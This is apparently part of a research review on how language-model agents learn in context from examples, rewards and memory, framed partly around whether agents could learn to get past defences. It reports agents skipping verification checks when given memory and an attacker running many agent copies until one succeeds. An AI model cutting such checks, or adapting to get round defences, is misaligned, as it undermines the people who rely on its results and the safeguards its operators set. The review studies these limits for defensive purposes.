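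For a grid of words, the model first reads a long random walk, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. It then sees up to ten examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down". Each example gives only a starting word and a finishing word. If "wing" lies two rows below "city", the correct answer for "city" is "wing". The model never sees the grid, so it has to work out the positions from the walk and the rule from the examples.

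The researchers could look inside four open-weight models, three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2. These models turn each word into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which changes with context. If a model has picked up the map, words that are neighbours on it should have similar representations. One of the measures that tests for this is

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the representation of word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The numerator sums the squared distances between neighbours and the denominator sums those between all pairs, so a lower E means neighbours sit relatively close together. E generally fell as the walk grew longer, which means the models had encoded the map.

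The models mostly failed to use the map. The best open-weight results were about 40%, on the smaller grid. Scores for one-step rules also overstate the models' ability, because picking any word that had appeared next to the starting word would be right about 30% of the time on a grid and 50% on a line. When the researchers stated every word's position, some models scored above 75% on the smaller grid, so working out the rule was not their main difficulty. The map was also weaker in the models' representations of the same words when those words appeared in the rule examples.

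A simpler test separated storing the map from using it. The models could reliably continue a walk they were already writing. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply, although the map was at least as clear in their representations. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* when researchers can detect it but the model does not use it to respond. An agent may therefore read the evidence for a new rule, and even encode the rule, without acting on it.

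Lepori and colleagues also tested four closed models that reason in writing before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did reasonably well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored near 100% when told the positions. They could often recognise from a walk that the words formed a grid of a certain size, though the lenient grading did not require them to place any word correctly.

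These models all date from 2025, and the tests measured what they could do by reading and reasoning. An agent that could run code might do much better, because a short program can list which words appear side by side and rebuild the grid from that list. The rule examples would then show which way is down. Lepori and colleagues did not test this, but the Brainfuck results give good reason to expect running code would help.

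### How many examples, and which ones

A model that fails with three examples might succeed with thousands. Upasani and colleagues, who ran the bank-message test described earlier, also tried up to 32 examples on other tasks with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows some of their results as percentages, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

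| Task | Baseline | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction (FDA) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| English–German translation | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

Most of the gain came from the first four examples. Accuracy on the graduate-level questions then fell almost to its starting level. In a separate test with worked reasoning instead of plain answers, accuracy also rose up to four examples, then levelled off and declined. Upasani and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning compete for the model's attention.

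In the bank-message test, accuracy levelled off at about the point where the context was full. The largest prompt had 5,390 examples and filled the 128,000-token limit (a token is a word or part of a word), so the test cannot show how a longer context would have affected accuracy.

The choice of examples mattered more than their order. One method picked the examples most similar to each new message, with equal numbers from every category. With 77 examples it scored 83.4%, slightly better than the 82.3% reached with 5,390 examples picked at random from the whole collection. When the method itself picked 5,390 examples, the set was made up of near-duplicates and the score was only 67.4%.

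*In-Context Adaptation* found that transformers (the type of network behind most language models) tended to follow accidental correlations in examples from a new environment. Rebuilding the context to avoid this improved their reasoning. An agent's own history raises the same problem because, unless the harness selects from it, it consists of whatever the agent happened to try.

### Does context only activate what training supplied?

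In a workshop abstract for *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra argued from their early results that examples in the context mainly activate what a model already has from training and do not produce genuine learning. If this holds in general, defenders could stop a fixed-weight agent with anything unfamiliar enough.

Upasani and colleagues' results fit this view well. Four examples cannot teach a model school science, so a jump from 38.8% to 93.7% must come mostly from showing it what kind of answer the test requires. Prior training also affects how much a model benefits from the same examples. With 3,850 bank messages in the prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 80.8% if its developers had trained it to follow instructions, compared with 33.9% without that training.

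Examples also seem to help more when a new language resembles an old one. According to Sharma and Chopra, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) found that examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python. Context can also activate the wrong skill, as when the models in ARC Prize's replays mistook new games for familiar ones.

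Other results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models learn nothing from examples. *CFLBench* tests models on new languages with unusual *control flow*, the order in which a program's commands run. GPT-5.2 scored 94.7% on tasks it could solve by generalising from examples, but 60.5% on tasks that required it to write test programs and revise its ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped further, from 94.7% to 42.1%. These models found experimenting harder, yet GPT-5.4's near-perfect agent scores depended on doing it well.

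Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) tests models on TIS-100, a puzzle game in which players program a set of tiny linked processors. Fans have spent a decade competing to write the fastest and shortest solutions. In November, Wincon gave 16 models the game's manual, withheld the players' leaderboard, and told them to keep improving their programs for 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle. On 18 of 55 puzzles, the models found better trade-offs between speed and size than any on the leaderboard, and they set three outright speed records. Training may have included some of the players' solutions, but probably not programs that beat all of them. Human players improved on most of the new programs within days.

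The dispute depends partly on what counts as a skill. If the skill is writing Brainfuck, the claim is wrong, because GPT-5.4 gained something from its context and files that it could not show when only prompted. If the skill is programming in general, the claim may be right, because training supplied that skill and the ban on generators showed how heavily the agent relied on it. Even then, the claim offers no protection, because an agent that can program, run tests and correct its mistakes can do many things it never practised. Training still matters, since Haiku had the same manual, interpreter and helper code as stronger agents and made almost no progress.

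Sharma and Chopra note that a fully causal claim would need a made-up language and control over how much of it models see in training. Researchers could train otherwise identical models on none, a little or a lot of that language, then freeze the weights and give each model the same manual and interpreter. The model with no exposure should stay near zero however much feedback it receives if context only activates existing skill, but its score should climb over the session if it can learn the language in context. The experiment would also need a matched group without memory and some models trained on very little ordinary code, since skill in Python may explain most of the performance.

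Nobody appears to have run this experiment. The closest substitutes use languages that models cannot have seen. *EsoBench* (CaseysEvals, 2025) has models learn a private language by exploring it, and 9 of the first 16 models solved only one problem in six. Models cannot recall a private language from training, but the benchmark cannot measure how much they borrow from languages they already know.

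## Learning from reward by trial and error

GPT-5.4 learned to produce working Brainfuck by running its programs and reading their output. Many obstacles give an agent much less information. A login page only accepts or refuses a password, and a spam filter can block a message without indicating which words triggered it. The agent then has to learn from *reward*, a number that records how well an attempt went but not what to change.

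Reinforcement learning normally uses reward to adjust a model's weights, making actions that led to high reward more likely. *In-context reinforcement learning* keeps the weights fixed. The agent's context contains its past attempts and their rewards, which the agent should use to do better on its next attempt.

### Measuring improvement over several attempts

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to test for this. An agent attempts the same task T times. Each attempt, called an episode, restarts the task under the same rules, so in a maze the agent returns to the start and the walls stay where they were. The record of every earlier episode stays in the context.

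Let G⁽ᵉ⁾ be the total reward in episode e, and J*(M) the average reward per episode that the best possible strategy would earn on task M. The *in-context regret* after T episodes is

Reg_T(M) = T · J*(M) − E[G⁽¹⁾ + … + G⁽ᵀ⁾]

where E is the average over chance events in the environment and in the agent's choices. Regret is the reward an agent loses, on average, by not playing the best strategy from the start.

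Suppose that reaching the exit of a maze earns a reward of 1 and that the best strategy always gets there. An agent succeeds 20% of the time in its first episode, 50% in its second and 80% in its third. It collects 1.5 on average, compared with 3 for the best strategy, so its regret is 1.5. An agent that succeeds half the time in every episode has the same regret, although it learns nothing. If the first agent stays at 80%, a fourth episode adds 0.2 to its regret and 0.5 to the other agent's. With only three episodes, the success rate in each one is more informative than total regret.

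### When the rewards are wrong

Language models often improve when they can see their past attempts and rewards. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) reported that models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters learned classification tasks this way, though they reasoned poorly about their errors. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) also described language models as in-context reinforcement learners. But an agent might improve just from seeing earlier attempts, whatever their rewards. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by falsifying the rewards.

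The researchers used two sets of short Python problems, where the reward was the share of tests a program passed, and ScienceWorld, a multi-step text simulation of school science experiments. The model saw raw records of its earlier attempts at the same task. In some runs, each record included its true reward. In others, the researchers left the rewards out, replaced them with random values, or flipped them so that the best attempt had the lowest score. A baseline model tried each task afresh with no history.

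With Qwen-3.5-9B, a history with true rewards and one with flipped rewards both clearly beat the baseline on all three benchmarks, though the flipped rewards did slightly worse than the true ones on the Python problems. Histories with random or missing rewards did about as well as the history with true rewards.

In these runs the model built up a different history under each condition, which could have hidden an effect of the rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every condition used the same five past attempts and only the rewards differed. They tested six models on 30 problems from each Python set, for a total of 360 problem-model pairs.

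| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| History with true rewards did not help | 213 | 59.2% |
| It helped, but flipped or random rewards did at least as well | 133 | 36.9% |
| It helped, and true rewards did best | 14 | 3.9% |

The first row contains no improvement for rewards to explain, so a fairer count is that true rewards did best in 14 of the 147 pairs where the history helped. Even those 14 could be chance, because if rewards had no effect, true rewards would come first out of three about a third of the time, apart from ties. Ties count against true rewards here, and they are likely on easy problems that a model solves under every condition. The test could therefore miss a modest effect, but a large one should have produced far more than 14 pairs.

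### Why it looks like imitation

Kwon and colleagues then measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated itself. For each problem, they put ten past attempts in the context, generated 500 new programs, and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten. Without the past attempts in the context, 16.3% matched by coincidence, compared with 34.3% when the model saw the attempts but not their rewards. It repeated the worst attempt 3.1% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the best attempt 1.8% of the time, up from 1.1%, so seeing the attempts did not lead it to favour the good ones.

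Adding true rewards lowered the repetition rate of the worst attempt to 2.5% and raised that of the best to 3.0%. Kwon and colleagues conclude that a reward label has at most about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all. That figure compares a label with no label for the worst attempt. Flipping a true label has twice the effect, about 27%. For the best attempt, the true reward added 1.2 points to the repetition rate, more than the 0.7 points added by showing it. The model responded to rewards, but weakly compared with other features of the history. Moving the best attempt to the end raised its repetition rate from 3.0% to 13.2%. Labelling every attempt a failure lowered repetition of the ten attempts only from 30.5% to about 27%, and an instruction to try something different left it at about 30%.

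An ideal learner would ignore the order of its attempts when the rules stay the same. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested small transformers trained specifically to learn from reward. Rearranging the history of attempts without changing the information in it changed what the transformers chose, even when their overall performance was close to that of a well-established statistical method.

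On one set of Python problems, corrupted histories worked about as well as real ones. The average reward was 0.245 with a real history, 0.243 when the researchers shuffled lines in the middle of each program, 0.251 when they spliced in pieces of other programs, and 0.242 when they inserted a random token that stopped the code from running. With attempts at a different problem, it fell to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues infer that the model relies on the surface form of attempts at the right task, not on whether they are correct.

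A language model is trained to continue a text in keeping with what came before. After a page of attempts at one problem, it is more likely to produce another attempt of the same kind, and a score next to each one changes this only a little. Kwon and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Sewon Min and others, who found that worked examples help models even when the labels are random.

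The corruption tests support this account less strongly than the repetition tests do. A program with shuffled lines still contains the right function names and formulas, which a competent programmer could use. In ScienceWorld, the agent scored −42.2 with a real history and −43.0 with attempts at a different task, so there was hardly any benefit for the researchers to explain.

The models were also small or mid-sized. Three were open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The prompts asked for code or a single action without explanation, and ScienceWorld replies were limited to 32 tokens, which left little room to reason about rewards. But the two GPT-5 models reasoned privately before answering, and true rewards still did best in only 4 of their 120 pairs, so lack of reasoning is not the whole explanation. The reward may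 also have added little information, because a model can often judge a Python program by reading it. Reward might matter more for an obstacle whose workings the agent cannot see.

The study's conclusions apply only to raw histories, not to written reflections. When the researchers replaced the attempts with the model's own summary of what had gone wrong, repetition fell to about 12%, below the level with no history. That removes the copying, though the programs could still be wrong in new ways. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that written analysis helps a model learn more from a reward. In that study, a model commented on each past action in light of what happened next. In a simple game about fetching a key to open a door, this identified the actions that mattered with about a hundredth of the data that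 a standard statistical method needed. The full system then trains the lessons into the weights.

### Rewards against expectations

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tests what happens when the reward contradicts something the model already believes, which Kwon and colleagues did not test. In this simple task, a model repeatedly chooses among three options that pay 75, 50 and 25 on average, and it sees the average payment so far from each option it has tried. The options' names have nothing to do with the rules of the task. In the misleading version, the option called "Highest" pays 25 on average and the one called "Lowest" pays 75.

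The table gives regret on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. Choosing at random would score 0.5. Each option's payment did not vary in these runs, so trying each option once was enough to find the best.

| Model | Meaningless names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
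| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

A standard algorithm that uses only the numbers scored 0.15. Misleading names made two of the models do much worse than chance, because they picked the option with the attractive name, received a reward of 25, and kept choosing it. In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo scored 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option every time. Gemini was misled less often but still scored 0.56 when the misleading names drew on its prior knowledge of clothing.

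The models explored much more when every reward was negative, although the gaps between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues think the models evaluate rewards relative to an expected scale. On this account, a model that has not yet seen 75 treats 25 as acceptable, but tries something else after receiving −75. All three models are fairly small, and an agent built on a stronger one might routinely test the other options. Still, an agent can fail to get past an obstacle because it settles for a mediocre result and stops exploring.

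### ORBIT: training a model to learn from its attempts

Lin and colleagues asked whether training could make a model better at using its own experience. Their method, ORBIT, was published in February 2026 and applies reinforcement learning to open-weight Qwen3 models that play five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model plays three episodes of the same game in a row with the full record of play in its context, and the training reward is the number of episodes it wins. The model can therefore get a higher reward by using the first episode to gather information that helps it win the next two, whereas training on single episodes never rewards this strategy. Researchers call the approach *meta-reinforcement learning* because the model learns how to learn.

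For each game, the model produces four separate runs of three episodes each, and training compares each run's result with the average of the four. If the runs win 0, 1, 1 and 2 episodes, the average is 1. The update makes the choices in the run with two wins more likely and the choices in the run with no wins less likely.

After 100 updates, the researchers froze the weights and tested the model on two games that were not in the training set, with 256 instances of each. In Maze, it could see only the squares next to it and had nine moves per episode. In Mastermind, it had three guesses per episode to find a hidden sequence. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in its third episode.

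| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Single episodes of the five games | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

The Mastermind test was somewhat familiar, since Wordle also gives feedback on guesses at a hidden sequence. But practice with Wordle cannot explain the gain, because the model trained on single episodes had the same practice and did worse than the original model. ORBIT's success rate also rose from one episode to the next in both games.

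Lin and colleagues counted how many new states, such as unvisited squares, the model reached after failing its first episode. The original model reached 1.64, the model trained on single episodes reached 4.11, and ORBIT reached 4.69. Most of the increase came from single-episode training. ORBIT's lead in success was larger than its lead in new states, so it probably also made better use of what it found.

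With 14 billion parameters, the ORBIT model matched the average success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort on the two games. Results improved from 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters, mainly in the third episode. First-episode results improved little and in some cases got worse in the largest model. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may spend the first episode exploring. Their comparison of sizes is somewhat biased towards this pattern, because for each size they reported the saved version of the model with the best third-episode score on the test games. The evidence is also limited to short games, because the 32,768-token context had room for only three episodes.

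The weights did not change during the test, so the improvement between the first and third episodes is in-context adaptation. But the difference between the original model and ORBIT came entirely from training, so an agent's weights determine how well it adapts in context. In the terms of Chevin and colleagues' model of birds, training raised b, the amount by which an individual can adjust within its lifetime, and every copy of the trained weights starts with the higher value. A defender's measurement of how well today's agents adapt may therefore not hold for the next model, even if that model has learned nothing about the defender's system.

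Training can improve exploration within a single episode too. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained an agent to do household tasks in a text simulation, with a penalty for repeated, uninformative actions. The agent needed about 16% fewer actions than one trained without the penalty, on tasks where both found the target. When it failed, it was usually still reaching new states, while the other agent mostly repeated itself until it ran out of steps.

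### Unknown partners

An unfamiliar partner is harder to learn about than a maze, because the partner may respond to things the agent can't see. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026, ICML) studies this with a version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, but each sees only part of it. The recipe changes after every correct delivery, and a wrong dish loses points. The agent has to work out how its partner behaves from their earlier games.

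The agents in the published comparison are not language models but transformers trained on records of the game with one of two methods. *Algorithm Distillation* trains a transformer on the complete learning history of another program, from its first games to its best ones, and is meant to make the transformer improve in the same way in a new setting. A *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* is trained to predict the best action from a sample of experience in a task. Some of the agents' partners had been trained by reinforcement learning, and others followed handwritten rules. Each partner played the same way throughout, so the agent did not have to deal with a partner that was adjusting to it.

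Both methods had worked in single-player games. With unfamiliar partners or kitchens, they often scored below an agent that acted at random, and their scores did not clearly improve over many episodes. The penalty for wrong dishes may partly explain this, since an agent that acts confidently on a wrong guess can lose more points than one that rarely delivers anything.

These transformers lack the general knowledge that a language model gets from text, so their failure is poor evidence about how a language model agent would handle an unknown partner. It is still a reason for caution about the ORBIT result, because training meant to produce in-context adaptation may work only for situations that resemble the training.

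### Exploration in the models of late 2026

Learning by trial and error also depends on choosing useful trials. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, September 2026) gave ten frontier systems a small programming language and a manual that misstated many of the language's rules. One hidden rule altered every whole number in a program, so a command to print 100 printed 127. The systems ran test programs of their own choosing in four rounds, then solved 70 new problems without tools. Each system did this three times. The table shows four of the ten systems.

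| Model | Before exploring | Best run | Average run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.4% | 79.0% | 39.7% | 6.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% |

With the same number of turns but no feedback, every system scored between 0.5% and 11.0%, so the gains came from evidence rather than extra thinking. The systems also did better when they chose their own experiments. Nine of the ten were less accurate when they had to repeat the experiments from the best of their three runs, though luck in that run may explain part of the drop.

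These models learned far more from experience than Kwon and colleagues' did, but they were much stronger and had much richer feedback. Unlike a score, a program's output can show which rule is wrong. The large gap between runs matters for defence because an attacker can start many copies of an agent and needs only one to succeed.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) tested something closer to an unannounced change in a defence. An agent makes a series of decisions in a setting such as finance or cybersecurity, and a hidden rule determines the reward for each decision. The agent can try out made-up cases before deciding. Partway through, the rule changes without notice: one factor stops mattering, a new one replaces it, and another starts to work in the opposite direction. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and perfect choice 100%, Gemini 3.8 Flash led the eight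 models with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9%.

The six models that had learned something before the change lost an average of 26.9 points of accuracy immediately after it. By the end, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. In 36.3% of the episodes that the researchers could compare, a model described the rule the same way before and after the change. Forcing the models to try more cases did not help, but letting them keep the details of their past decisions raised the average score by 9.4 points. The standard test deletes those details and keeps only the payoffs, so part of the weakness comes from the harness, as it did in ARC Prize's games. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's models.

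Random variation in the feedback causes a different problem, because a good result may be luck. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 measurements in a simulated laboratory to find the best of 160,000 candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75% of its measurements to re-test candidates it had already tried, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%. On the main, computer-generated set of candidates, all five models ended with a worse choice than a simple script that used 24% of its measurements for re-tests. The models' choices had values of 7.62 to 7.76, slightly below the script's 7.87, and the researchers had tuned the script after seeing how different settings performed. The models also had no tools, whereas a coding agent could have written such a script itself.

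Physical tasks were still difficult in October. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested six frontier models as physical agents that had to search a scene and handle objects. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 23.8% of episodes and GPT-6 Astra in 23.2%. Most failures occurred because the agent stopped exploring too early. In 7–13% of failures, the agent disturbed something that the task depended on, which a reset would hide in a video game.

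The evidence on learning over many long attempts changed within a few months. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement at Earthborne Rangers when they played it up to 30 times with notes. Earthborne Rangers is an obscure card-based game that takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models rarely tried different decks, although the choice of deck could roughly double the maximum score.

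By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing 5 more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Other frontier models gained 2 to 3. The two-playthrough and ten-playthrough scores both count the better of the last two playthroughs, so the gain isn't due to extra chances at a lucky score. GPT-6 Astra's score had also jumped in September, when it discovered how to bypass much of the game's difficulty with one card. Earlier models had played the card without discovering its full potential, and the best human player also used it. Epoch AI then banned the card to measure broader skill. The result with the card is at least as relevant as the result without it for judging whether an agent would get past a defence, since one such discovery may be enough.

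## Repeated work in one environment

An agent that replays Earthborne Rangers plays the same game each time. At work, an agent more often does a series of different tasks in one environment, such as a company's code or its customer database. File names, conventions and tools stay the same from task to task, so what the agent learns about them in one task can help it in later ones. An intruder that spends days inside one computer system can also reuse what it learns there.

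### Context and weights on the same tasks

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared context with weights on 109 tasks: 22 bug reports for xarray (a Python library), 21 file-handling jobs, 22 laboratory measurements and 44 faulty database queries to repair. They shuffled each environment's tasks into five orders and ran every method on all five.

Qwen3.5-9B made 16 parallel attempts at each task with the same context and weights, and its score was the share that succeeded. It could learn from the attempts, and from feedback such as the number of tests passed, only after this scored round. It then made at least one more round of 16 attempts, which gave it experience but did not count towards the score.

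The context methods replayed complete records of past attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. The best rule kept only successful attempts, at most one per task, and added records only until the space was full. The researchers trained the weights with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group, much as ORBIT does. The table shows average success rates, with the same memory rule in both columns that use context.

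| Environment | No adaptation | Context only | GRPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| File-handling apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| Financial database | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |

With its weights fixed, the agent gained 20.6 points, about nine-tenths of what it gained with both methods. The researchers chose the best memory rule after seeing the results, which slightly inflates this gain, but even the worst of their four rules reached 43.5%. The further gain from GRPO is less certain, because it was only 2.2 points with the best memory rule, and success on the file-handling tasks fell. Self-distillation, another way of updating the weights, trains a model to act as it would if it had already seen a successful attempt or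 feedback on its own attempt. Used alone, it scored 27.1%, below the agent that did not adapt.

Memory helped partly because the agent had to explore less. It searched the code less, looked around the laboratory less, and almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation. On the last laboratory task in one of the task orders, the agent with memory averaged 1.9 looks around the laboratory per attempt and succeeded in all 16 attempts, while the agent trained with GRPO averaged 5.1 looks and succeeded in 5 attempts.

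The researchers also tested memories and trained weights separately in agents that had used both methods. One of these agents solved 43.8% of the repository tasks with both, 32.1% with only the trained weights and 23.6% with only the memory. It had already seen these tasks, so it may have memorised some of the answers. Records from each of the other three environments improved work on the code repository, but records from other environments made the agent worse at file handling. A new copy that inherits an agent's files may therefore start out worse in a different environment than it would without them. These tests used only one task order.

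### Skipping checks

The database tasks gained least from context, probably because memory led the agent to skip test queries. The agent had five turns per attempt, enough to test a query before submitting it. By the last task in one order, none of the 16 attempts with memory included a test, while every attempt without memory did. An agent can learn table names from earlier tasks, but not whether a newly repaired query returns the right rows. With memory, the agent submitted more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

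Lack of memory space is a less likely explanation. Under the rules that kept the best attempt from every round, 15 to 19 of the 43 earlier database tasks fitted in memory by the end. Only 3 to 6 of the 21 earlier repository tasks fitted, yet success on repository tasks more than doubled.

Adding GRPO restored some of the checking. With memory and GRPO together, the agent tested fewer database queries at first and then returned towards its original habit. It also more often re-ran checks after editing code and looked at the results of its actions in the apps. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In one attempt, the agent with memory alone asked each of three roommates for $31.25 and submitted at once. With GRPO as well, it asked each for $29.75, read the three requests back and then submitted. All 16 attempts with both methods succeeded, compared with 10 with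 memory alone.

Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that remembered attempts encourage shortcuts and that reward discourages them. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the higher scores, and some of their examples suggest otherwise. On one database task, the agent with memory and GRPO tested a query in every attempt but succeeded in 2 of 16, while the agent with memory and self-distillation succeeded in 6 without ever testing one. A next experiment could leave the weights alone and have the harness refuse any untested answer. If that worked as well as GRPO, the missing checks would be a fault of the harness rather than a limit of the weights.

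All these results come from one model with 9 billion parameters, running without private reasoning and replaying raw records. A stronger model might skip fewer checks or make better use of a long history, so its gains may differ in size. The agent also had at least 32 attempts at each task and received feedback on them. A system that locks out a user after three failures would give it much less to learn from.

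### Raw history, notes and their cost

Frontier models show a similar benefit from unedited history. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, or CL-Bench, tested them in June on series of related tasks in six fields, including software, sales forecasting, poker and radio monitoring. Each series had a hidden regularity, such as an opponent's strategy, that an agent could learn only from experience. The measure of learning is

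gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r_with is the average reward with memory, r_without is the same system's reward when it starts each task afresh, and r_max is the highest possible reward. An agent that rises from 40 points to 55 out of 100 has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The table gives the average gain over the six fields for several systems.

| How the agent remembers | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
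|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Its own notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Its own notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

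Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did outperform the notepads and the playbook, but Mem0 matched full history with the same model, and the margins of error are too wide to rank the top few systems. The result suggests that tests of elaborate memory systems need plain history as a comparison. Without it, researchers may credit the memory system with gains that would have come from keeping the full history.

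One CL-Bench task shows how a defensive change might affect an agent's memory. The agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and earns more reward for using fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes the format of some columns. Agents often kept early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 with full history made nearly all its gain after it had received feedback under the new conditions, and almost none on the first task after a change. Rearranging a system may therefore delay such an agent without keeping it out for long. Making fewer queries raises the score here, but in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment the same habit meant submitting untested answers. The habit's usefulness depends on whether the environment has changed since the agent last checked it.

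Rewriting an agent's instructions can also erase old knowledge. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. One method repeatedly revised the model's instructions without changing its weights. With this method, accuracy on the financial questions rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then fell nearly back to its starting level during the biology stage. The three subjects had little in common, so this was a harsher test than a series of tasks in one repository. In a simulated Gmail account, where each step built on the one before, a playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5%. Success on ten-step jobs was close to zero with or without the playbook.

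Knowledge kept in context also uses resources each time the agent runs. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) measured this with Qwen3.6-35B in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*. Thirty people each worked with an agent on 20 tasks, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. Some agents turned their user's corrections into notes and written procedures, others were trained on the corrections, and the rest did not adapt. Notes and training improved quality by similar amounts. On abstracts, the share of the user's criteria that an agent met unaided rose from 81.7% to 85.4% with notes and from 82.8% to 86.5% with training.

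On abstracts, the agents with trained weights needed 62.6% fewer input tokens than the agents with notes, and on charts they needed 88.3% fewer. Agents with notes also wrote longer output than unadapted agents, by 20.1% on abstracts and 6.1% on charts, mostly because their messages to the user were longer. These figures exclude the training itself. An operator with a few tasks would probably spend less by using notes, while one running thousands of copies in the same environment would have a reason to train.

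### Exploring a website before the first task

An agent can also gather experience before anyone gives it a task. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents two aids for agents on unfamiliar websites and software tools: a small parameter update and a set of notes from exploration.

The update deals with unfamiliar labels. Suppose a travel site has a button marked "Go" where the model expects "Search". Just before a model picks its next token, it holds an internal representation H, which a matrix W converts into a score for every possible token. Chen and colleagues add a short list of numbers, δ, to H:

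scores = (H + δ)Wᵀ

δ is reset to zero at the start of each episode, so nothing carries over from the previous one. Before every action, one training step adjusts δ so that the model better predicts the text it has just read, which makes it more likely to produce words on the page, such as "Go". The original weights stay fixed, but δ is a trained parameter, so an agent that uses it doesn't strictly have fixed weights. The method adds about 3% to the running time and needs access to the model's internals.

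The notes record unfamiliar consequences of actions, such as "Go" opening a calendar instead of showing flights. A model invents ten types of user for each website, and an agent explores the site as each type for up to 30 steps. After every action, a model writes down what changed. Another model removes the obvious and repeated entries, and the rest go into the agent's context for every later task. This fully counts as in-context adaptation, and anyone can copy the notes to another agent.

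The table shows GPT-4.1's success on WebArena with and without the notes. WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of common types of website.

| Website | Tasks | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 187 | 37% | 33% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
| GitLab (code hosting) | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
| Reddit | 106 | 29% | 42% |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2% | 23% |

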